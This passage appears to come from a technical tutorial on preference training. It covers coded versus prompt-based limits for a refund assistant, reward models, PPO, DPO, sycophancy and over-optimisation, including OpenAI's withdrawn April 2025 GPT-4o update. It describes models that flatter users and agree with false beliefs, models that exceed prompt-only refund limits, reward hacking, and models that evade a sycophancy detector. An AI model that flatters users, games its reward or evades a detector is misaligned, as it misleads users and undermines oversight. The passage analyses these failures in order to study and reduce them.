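| Tool | Days or weeks, plus upkeep | Fees and extra tokens | Under a second to minutes | It returns the wrong record, or the model does not call it | Update the data or the tool |
| Preference feedback | Usually the highest | Depends on the supplier | Usually none | Training rewards the wrong quality | Collect new comparisons and train again |

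### An expected-cost example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the refund assistant handles 1,000 requests a day and has its $100 limit only in the prompt. It breaks the limit in 0.5% of requests, and each breach costs the shop $80. A limit in code would stop every breach but would wrongly block 1% of requests, perhaps because it does not recognise an exception that a manager has approved. Each wrong block costs $6 in staff time. The daily costs are

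Prompt only: 1,000 × 0.005 × $80 = $400

Coded limit: 1,000 × 0.01 × $6 = $60

The coded limit saves $340 a day, even though two in three of its blocks are wrong. More generally, code is cheaper when q × c < p × L, where p is the breach rate, L the loss per breach, q the rate of wrong blocks and c the cost of handling one. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Figure | In the example | The prompt alone is cheaper if it is |
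|---|---|---|
| Breach rate (p) | 0.5% | below 0.075% |
| Loss per breach (L) | $80 | below $12 |
| Wrongly blocked requests (q) | 1% | above 6.7% |
| Cost of handling a wrong block (c) | $6 | above $40 |

A newer model could therefore reverse the choice. If it broke the limit in only 0.05% of requests, the breaches would cost $40 a day, less than the $60 for wrong blocks. Staff would also have to handle the five requests a day that the code blocks correctly. At $6 each, these add $30 a day to the cost of the coded limit and raise the break-even loss per breach from $12 to $18.

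The number of requests does not affect which option costs less per day, but it affects how soon the code pays for itself. If the limit cost $6,800 to build, the shop would recover the money in 20 days. At ten requests a day, it would take 2,000 days.

At the same prices, a correct block saves $80 and a wrong one costs $6, so a check saves money only if more than 6/86 of its blocks, about 7%, are correct. The airline baggage check, with 2 correct blocks in 42, or about 5%, would lose money even at these favourable prices.

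The calculation uses averages, which suits small, frequent losses. If one breach could ruin the shop, the owner might reasonably write the limit in code even where relying on the prompt looked cheaper.

### Accuracy against delay

Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, measured how much time tools add. They compared a single model call with an agent that made a plan, called tools and revised the plan if it needed more evidence. One task was to answer factual questions about events, with either Wikipedia search or DBpedia, a public database of facts taken from Wikipedia. The other was to write persuasive replies to posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, with or without web search.

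| Task | Model | Set-up | Accuracy | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | GPT-4o | Single call | 47.5% | about 8 s |
| Events | GPT-4o | Planning and DBpedia | 67.5% | about 317 s |
| Events | GPT-4o-mini | Single call | 35% | about 7 s |
| Events | GPT-4o-mini | Planning and Wikipedia | 55% | about 84 s |
| Persuasion | GPT-4o | Single call | 70% | about 6 s |
| Persuasion | GPT-4o | Planning and web search | 40% | 21–27 s |
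| Persuasion | GPT-4o-mini | Single call | 75% | about 6 s |
| Persuasion | GPT-4o-mini | Planning and web search | 50% | 150–216 s |

On the event questions, both models gained 20 points. GPT-4o took about 15 extra seconds per point gained, and GPT-4o-mini took about four. GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia also beat GPT-4o without tools, at a sixteenth of the price per token. However, it used many more tokens, and the study doesn't report the dollar cost per question, so the saving is uncertain.

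The persuasion results are weaker evidence. A reply counted as correct if it shared enough words with a human-written reply, so a good argument in different words could be marked wrong. Both tasks also had only 40 scored examples, half of which the researchers had used to tune the prompts. GPT-4o's gain on events was eight more correct answers. The agent received planning and tools together, so separating their effects would require an ablation (removing one part at a time).

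The models date from 2024, so the exact times are of little use now, but extra steps still take time. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), a model that chose which notes from earlier work to put in the prompt raised accuracy on difficult science questions from 64.7% to 78.0%. The time per question rose from 16.9 to 76.6 seconds, of which 58.8 were spent choosing the notes. Coded checks add far less time. The *NOMOS* rules took microseconds per decision, while a model-based checker lengthened the average customer-service run by 74%.

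Ghoshal and Al-Bustami recommend starting with a single call, often to a small model, and adding lookup and planning only for tasks that need outside evidence or several linked facts. A five-minute wait would be unacceptable in the shop's live chat but harmless in an overnight check of its refund records.

### What practitioners choose

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined a survey, in which 86 respondents described agents in production or pilot use, with interviews about 20 such agents. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person stepped in, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. The interviews showed a similar preference for control, as 16 of the 20 agents followed a sequence of tasks that developers had set in advance.

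Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models without further training, five fine-tuned them on example answers, at least for some clients, and one used reinforcement learning. Teams that avoided training mentioned the work and the need to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Two said that existing models already met their needs. Speed was sometimes a reason to train, and three of the four teams with strict time limits did.

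Human evaluation was the most common way to check an agent's work. Of 31 respondents, 74% used it, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rule-based checks. Respondents could select several methods, so the 74% includes anyone who used human evaluation at all, though the study's summary describes them as relying primarily on it.

These percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole industry. The survey was voluntary, every question was optional, and the researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts and at events about agents. Even in a random sample of 31, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and that margin would not account for bias in who chose to reply. The main results also leave out agents that never reached a pilot. If abandoned projects used short, supervised workflows just as often, those workflows may have done little to help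 the others survive.

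## Collecting human judgements and fitting a reward model

Preference training needs a score for every response the model generates during training, and there are far more responses than people could read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons and fit a reward model to predict which response people would prefer.

Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form of this method in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Labellers now usually compare two responses, and language models make many of the comparisons. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI judgements used to train the latest models is not public.

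### Instructions, prompts and responses

Collecting judgements starts with a written guide for labellers on what to reward and how to handle awkward cases. Companies rarely publish these guides. But Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that OpenAI released its InstructGPT guide, with pages of advice on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were, and later deleted it.

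The labelling guide affects what the reward model learns. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few large collection efforts with published methods, in which NVIDIA gathered 40,476 comparisons. NVIDIA instructed labellers of programming answers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these comparisons picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a test where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on style caused the low score.

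Prompts should resemble real use. Wang and colleagues took theirs from conversations people had shared with researchers, and sampled them by topic, difficulty or language. The refund shop could sample its own customer emails and include extra rare but difficult ones.

Builders then need responses to compare. Lambert recommends sampling them from the current version of the model, or a close relative, because each model writes differently and a reward model trained only on other models' responses may score the new model's inaccurately. Wang and colleagues instead used 17 models, which gives a public dataset more variety but matches any particular model less closely.

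### Recording the judgement

A rating scores one response on its own, for example from 1 to 5, while a ranking records which of two responses is better. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on rankings and keeps ratings as extra information. One reason is that people use number scales differently, so one labeller's 4 may be another's 3 even when they prefer the same response. But a ranking doesn't show whether the preferred response is good, since both may be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore let labellers mark that neither response was valid.

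Builders also have to decide whether to allow ties. If ties are allowed, labellers don't have to invent a preference, but the usual training method doesn't use tied pairs. Wang and colleagues offered six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no tie. When they averaged several people's answers, some pairs still came out as ties, and they left these out of training.

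Users' thumbs up or down are cheaper than paid labels and come from people with a real problem to solve. But each rating applies to only one response, so it requires a different training method, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Customers may also approve of any reply that promises a refund, even if the policy doesn't allow it. Paid labellers can follow a guide and check facts, but they may judge tone differently from a customer whose parcel is missing. Some companies combine the two approaches by occasionally asking users which of two replies is better.

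Single exchanges are the easiest to label, but a task such as a refund often takes several messages. In longer conversations, labellers can judge only the last reply, or judge the replies at every turn and continue with the one they chose. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answer. That person may favour a response that agrees with them. Using a second person avoids this but makes live conversations impractical. Wang and colleagues started from recorded conversations, had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier turns, and collected judgements only on the last reply.

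### Buying and cleaning the data

Lambert gives the example of a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration and expects to throw out a larger share of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. If the buyer's training software isn't ready, the comparisons can go stale because they describe an older version of the model. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never influenced a final model.

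This would be an odd way for a small shop to fix the tone of its replies. Lambert notes that many new teams skip collecting human judgements and use AI judgements or an existing reward model instead. The shop could also have its own staff compare a few hundred replies to test whether such a reward model's scores match their preferences.

Some of the cleaning can be automatic. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair. They dropped a pair if anyone had marked both responses invalid, or if even the three closest judgements differed by more than two points. Otherwise they averaged those three and rounded the result. For example, if four labellers give scores of 2, 2, 1 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second response, the rule removes the −3 and gives a final score of 2. This is sensible if the fourth labeller was careless, but not if that person was the only one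 to notice a mistake.

Filtering also makes agreement look better. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated only 0.39 for an earlier NVIDIA dataset after restoring the examples that its creators had filtered out. The earlier labellers gave ratings, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but filtering probably explains much of the difference.

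Labellers can also change their standards over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a labeller's condition while working biases the labels systematically. If many labellers tire late in a shift, for example, averaging their answers would not remove the effect.

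### Fitting the reward model

The standard method uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

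Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number. For each comparison, the training program scores both responses and calculates

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response trails by 2. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, because further passes can make the reward model memorise the examples.

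This method reproduces labellers' mistakes along with their preferences. Suppose a customer insists that worn shoes qualify for a refund, which the shop's policy rules out. Response A agrees with the customer and response B politely explains the policy. If 60% of labellers prefer A, the average loss for a gap Δ = r(A) − r(B) is

−0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln σ(−Δ)

This is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.6, which gives

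Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model therefore scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher than the correct one. If the gap were reversed, the average loss would be 0.75 instead of 0.67, so training pushes the model away from the correct ranking. Later training on this reward can make agreeable answers much more common, as happened with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

More labellers would only make the error more certain. Builders often replace the individual judgements with a majority vote before training. With five labellers, A wins the vote 68% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. The vote also removes the information that 40% chose B. If the data record only that A won, the loss for this pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so 0.41 is no longer the best fit. In practice, the gap stays finite because the reward model also learns from other pairs and passes through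 the data only once.

### Testing on held-out comparisons

Builders set some comparisons aside before training and measure how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labellers preferred. This test cannot reveal a mistake that the labellers share. A reward model that favoured the refund for worn shoes would match most of their choices and do well on the test.

Tests with known errors are more informative. For its chat questions, RM-Bench takes a good response written by a strong model and inserts errors, sometimes by changing a single word. People then check both versions. RM-Bench also varies the length and formatting of responses to test whether a reward model prefers a wrong answer that looks more thorough.

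Wang and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. Their reward model for English and programming preferred the better response 84.6% of the time when both were concise. When the worse response was longer, the figure fell to 59.8%, and extra formatting reduced it to 54.9%. A reward model they trained on comparisons in other languages was much less sensitive to length and formatting, with its accuracy falling only from 84.7% to 76.7%.

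However, the English reward model was more useful for training. A Llama model trained with it scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of chatbot answers, against 69.8 for one trained with the multilingual reward model. The multilingual reward model scored higher overall on RM-Bench, so accuracy on comparisons does not reliably predict training results. But a language model judges the answers in Arena Hard, and it may itself rate longer ones higher. The shop should read some of the resulting replies before it trusts either score.

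### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which response the labeller preferred but not why. If labellers like warm replies, and warm replies tend to be longer, a preference for length explains the data almost as well as a preference for warmth. Wang and colleagues asked labellers to give a reason in 10 to 50 words. These reasons help people audit the data, but the standard loss does not use them.

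Pooling the labels also loses legitimate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that labellers disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They read samples of these pairs and found that length contributed to the disagreement in 38% and 44% of them respectively, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or interpretation, but standard reward models scored the winning response higher by about as much as when labellers agreed.

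Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores instead of one, and these were better at identifying pairs that people disagree on. Builders still have to decide whose preference to follow. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. If the shop's older and younger customers prefer different styles, a single score will favour whichever group supplies more of the labels.

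Labellers also miss errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists labellers' preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common problem and suggests fact-checking or expert labels. Wang and colleagues encouraged labellers to search the web but banned them from using language models. Labellers comparing two replies from a refund assistant need to see the order record as well, because without it a polite offer of $84.10 looks just as good as the correct $94.10.

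### Unstable preferences and choice blindness

People do not always hold the preferences they report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for labellers who contradicted themselves in two public datasets of ratings. One labeller rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a request for help overriding a reactor's safety system a harmfulness score of 100 and gave a reworded version 0.

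The inconsistent labellers also tended to rate requests as less harmful, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove the remaining labellers were right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the pattern. The researchers also haven't shown that filtering produces a better reward model. Still, repeating a few items to check consistency, as they suggest, takes little extra work and seems worth doing.

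*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) studied choice blindness by testing whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After ten of these choices, they saw a single response, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to give a reason for choosing it. In four of the ten cases, it was the response they had rejected.

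Participants failed to point out the swap in 91% of the 200 trials that had one (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants never pointed out a swap. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the accuracy of the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, when shown it.

The 91% figure suggests that many preferences between unfamiliar texts are weak, and that a sensible written reason is poor evidence that the label is right. It is not an error rate for ordinary labels, because labelling software doesn't normally swap responses. It may also overstate how many people noticed nothing, since only explicit objections counted and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards.

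Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was much less sensitive, falling by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were wrong.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the difference. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer A, and 20% of all labels are then reversed at random. A still wins 74% of the time, but the fitted reward gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy does not change. Errors concentrated on close pairs do more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps, almost no useful signal remained. Builders should therefore track the size of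 the gaps as well as accuracy, and collect extra judgements on close pairs.

### AI judges and written criteria

A language model can replace some of the labellers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles and a model judges which of two responses follows them better. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, costs less than a cent. Fatigue also doesn't affect a model's judgements, and builders can use a model to relabel old data under new principles overnight.

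Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The part about noise seems right, but the refund example and the study of inconsistent labellers show that human errors can also lean in one direction. Language models can inherit a bias towards long or agreeable answers from training on human preferences, and they also have biases of their own. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

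A second AI judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each approve 10% of wrong labels independently, both will approve about 1% of them. If both are fooled by the same long answers, the figure could stay at 10%. *JABER* (2026) proposes a quality-control method that estimates this shared bias instead of counting every approval as independent evidence. A simpler precaution against position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and discard the result if the winner changes.

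Wu tested 15 AI judges by telling them, falsely, that they had preferred the other response. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. When Wu stated the choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the median judge changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This is a serious weakness if people can argue with the judge, but most labelling programs ask for one verdict and record it.

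Some developers train the reward model to write a critique before it gives a score. Wang and colleagues' best model of this kind scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.7% for their best ordinary reward model. Averaging 32 attempts raised the figure to 78.6%. Each attempt took more than 100 times as much computing as an ordinary score, so Wang and colleagues recommend the method for small evaluations but not for training.

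Written criteria, called rubrics, make it easier to see what a judgement is based on. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses several weighted criteria for each prompt, and treats a verifiable reward as the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. For the refund assistant, the shop might give 5 points for the correct amount, 3 for explaining the next step and 2 for acknowledging the customer's problem. A friendly reply with the wrong amount would get at most 5 out of 10, while a curt reply that gave the correct amount and explained the next step would get 8.

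The rubric would correct the labellers' preference for agreeable mistakes if the judge can see the order record. It also moves some of the human bias into the choice of criteria and weights, which other people can at least read and object to. But a rubric doesn't cover anything its writers forgot to list, and tone is hard to specify as a criterion.

Rubrics can be combined with other rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining program-checked rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. The shop could similarly use a program to check the refund amount, a rubric to grade the explanation, and its staff's comparisons only to judge the tone.

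## Training on the reward without amplifying its errors

In the worn-shoes example, 60% of labellers preferred a reply that wrongly agreed with the customer, so the reward model scored that reply 0.41 higher than the correct one. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. If that training is strong enough, even this small gap can lead the model to agree with mistaken customers most of the time.

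### The objective and its ideal solution

Developers don't simply maximise the reward, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to the responses it learned from. Without some restraint, the language model can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of his course on the subject, shows a model that repeated the word "Javascript" over and over. The training program therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The goal is to maximise

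average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from the starting model. The program estimates it by averaging ln(new probability / starting probability) over responses that the new model writes. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new model often writes things the starting model almost never would. β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β means a smaller penalty for drift. Many papers instead use β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here.

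For any single prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, since it involves every possible response, but the formula gives the ideal result of training.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the customer in 30% of its replies, all agreeing replies share one score, and all correct replies share another. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. Training multiplies them by e^(0.41β), or 1.5^β, because the score gap was ln(0.6/0.4). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for when 60% of labellers prefer the correct reply.

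| Optimisation strength (β) | Agreement if 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing reply | Agreement if 60% prefer the correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

At β = 5, the model agrees with the customer more often than the labellers did. The same training would almost remove the error if the labellers had disagreed with the customer more often than they agreed.

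### PPO, DPO and best-of-N sampling

Developers can only approximate the ideal solution. The classic method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a loop. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The program subtracts the drift penalty from each score. If a response has become twice as likely as it was in the starting model, the penalty at β = 5 is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.14. The program then adjusts the weights to make the better responses more likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the probabilities, and repeats the process with new responses.

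PPO is expensive because it has to run several models at once and generate new text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts by rearranging the ideal solution to express the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = (1/β) × ln(new probability of y / starting probability of y) + c

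The constant c is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so c cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the language model itself:

loss = −ln σ((1/β) × [ln(new/starting) for the chosen response − ln(new/starting) for the rejected one])

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Training reduces the loss by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model, but its objective has the same solution as PPO's, so reaching that solution would produce the same 76% in the example.

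Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights. It draws N responses from the starting model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. In the example, it returns an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the N agrees, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7ᴺ. That is 51% for two responses, 76% for four and 99.7% for sixteen. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.41. With a real reward model, scores also vary among the agreeing replies and among the others, which weakens the effect.

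### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong is called sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), worked out when training on a reward increases it. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the ideal solution, they proved that

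change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger values of e^(βr). In the worn-shoes example at β = 1, we can set the correct reply's reward to zero, so that e^(βr) is 1.5 for agreeing replies and 1 for correct ones. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105 and Z is 1.15. Agreement rises by 0.105/1.15, or about 9 points, from 30% to 39%.

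With two groups of responses, the formula becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting responses. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model is already sure of the answer. If it agreed only 1% of the time, training at β = 5 would raise that to 7%, not 76%.

When β is small, the direction of change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When β is large, a few very high scores can dominate the average of e^(βr) and reverse the direction. For example, suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the best 10% score 3. From a start of 30%, agreement rises to 34% at β = 0.5 but falls to 7% at β = 2, so increasing β does not always make the error worse.

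Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions to which a simulated user had added a wrong guess or an objection such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

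The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, and the measured gap predicted which way selection would move the model. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the two instructions may also have produced different styles. A reward model that scores an encouraging tone highly would appear to reward agreement. The PPO result also comes from a single pair of models.

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the ideal solution exactly. Real reward models learn from limited data, and developers stop PPO early, so the formula predicts the direction of change more reliably than its size. The worn-shoes example also assumes equal scores within each group.

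Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. On prompts that contain a false belief, the program subtracts λ from the reward of every agreeing response, where

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the example, the penalty λ is 0.41 at every β, which exactly cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what a model can learn from the reward. Subtracting a larger penalty of 1 at β = 5 would cut agreement to about 2%.

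They did not test the correction. Papadatos and Freedman found earlier that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The hard part is detecting agreement reliably, since a response can endorse a belief by leaving things out. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. When one user said they felt like a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

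OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

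A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 0.3 higher for a correct reply than for an agreeable one, while the ratings are 1.0 higher for the agreeable reply. If the ratings have a 20% weight and the main reward has the rest, the correct reply still leads by 0.04. If the ratings have a 30% weight, the agreeable reply leads by 0.09, and training pushes the model towards agreeable replies.

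OpenAI tested the update before release. The automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their main concern was tone and style, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests could hardly have settled whether the testers were right, because they partly measured the same short-term approval that the new reward encouraged.

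On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

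Lambert thinks the ratings overpowered the other rewards because reinforcement learning tends to improve whatever is easiest to improve. That is plausible, but OpenAI's account is more tentative and does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

### Preference data is only one source

If people generally preferred flattery, most comparison datasets should show it. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), looked for this preference in three public datasets. A language model graded how agreeable each response was and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On samples that people had also labelled, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched theirs about 92% of the time.

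The table gives the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was preferred.

| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

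The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it appears where the user is right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, because its voters clearly favoured agreeable answers to invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Shapira and colleagues suspect this bias is worse because Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test the idea. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these comparisons, so it is unknown how much sycophancy such training would cause.

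The instructions given to AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for desirable qualities. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause trouble and used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, to train a small Llama model on each. They trained it once with criteria that rewarded the quality and once with criteria that rewarded its opposite. The average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the criteria rewarded the quality and 36.9% when they rewarded its opposite. This difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. For 20 qualities picked at random, the difference went in both directions.

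Some sycophancy comes from pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished ones. When a prompt included somebody's wrong answer, even the base models moved towards it, and they moved further when the answer was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. However, base models rarely dropped a correct answer after the user objected. Every version with further training did so more often, including those that had received only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the only cause. Other studies have placed the origin of sycophancy at different stages, partly because they measured different behaviour.

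A model's behaviour also depends on what the harness puts in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that a short profile of the user placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

### Over-optimisation

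A reward model sometimes misjudges which responses its labellers would prefer, and a language model trained against it for long enough will learn to produce the responses it overrates. The reward then keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human judgements at every step. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, it followed

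gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models and more data both gave better results.

In these experiments, the drift penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports better results for the penalty: training small Pythia models with it stayed stable, while a version without it over-optimised severely at one model size. Lambert reports that most developers still use the penalty in 2026. Leaving out the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that DPO over-optimises in the same pattern, even before one full pass through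 the data.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one: the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of drift that the developers allow. Beyond K ≈ ln M, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. The returns from more data are also small. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it would raise the gain by only about 41%.

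They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gains well, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted almost equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, but have not yet used human labels or trained the language model itself.

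In both sets of experiments, the gold model supplied the labels, so the labels had no systematic bias. More data would not remove a bias like the one in the worn-shoes example.

### What preference training improves

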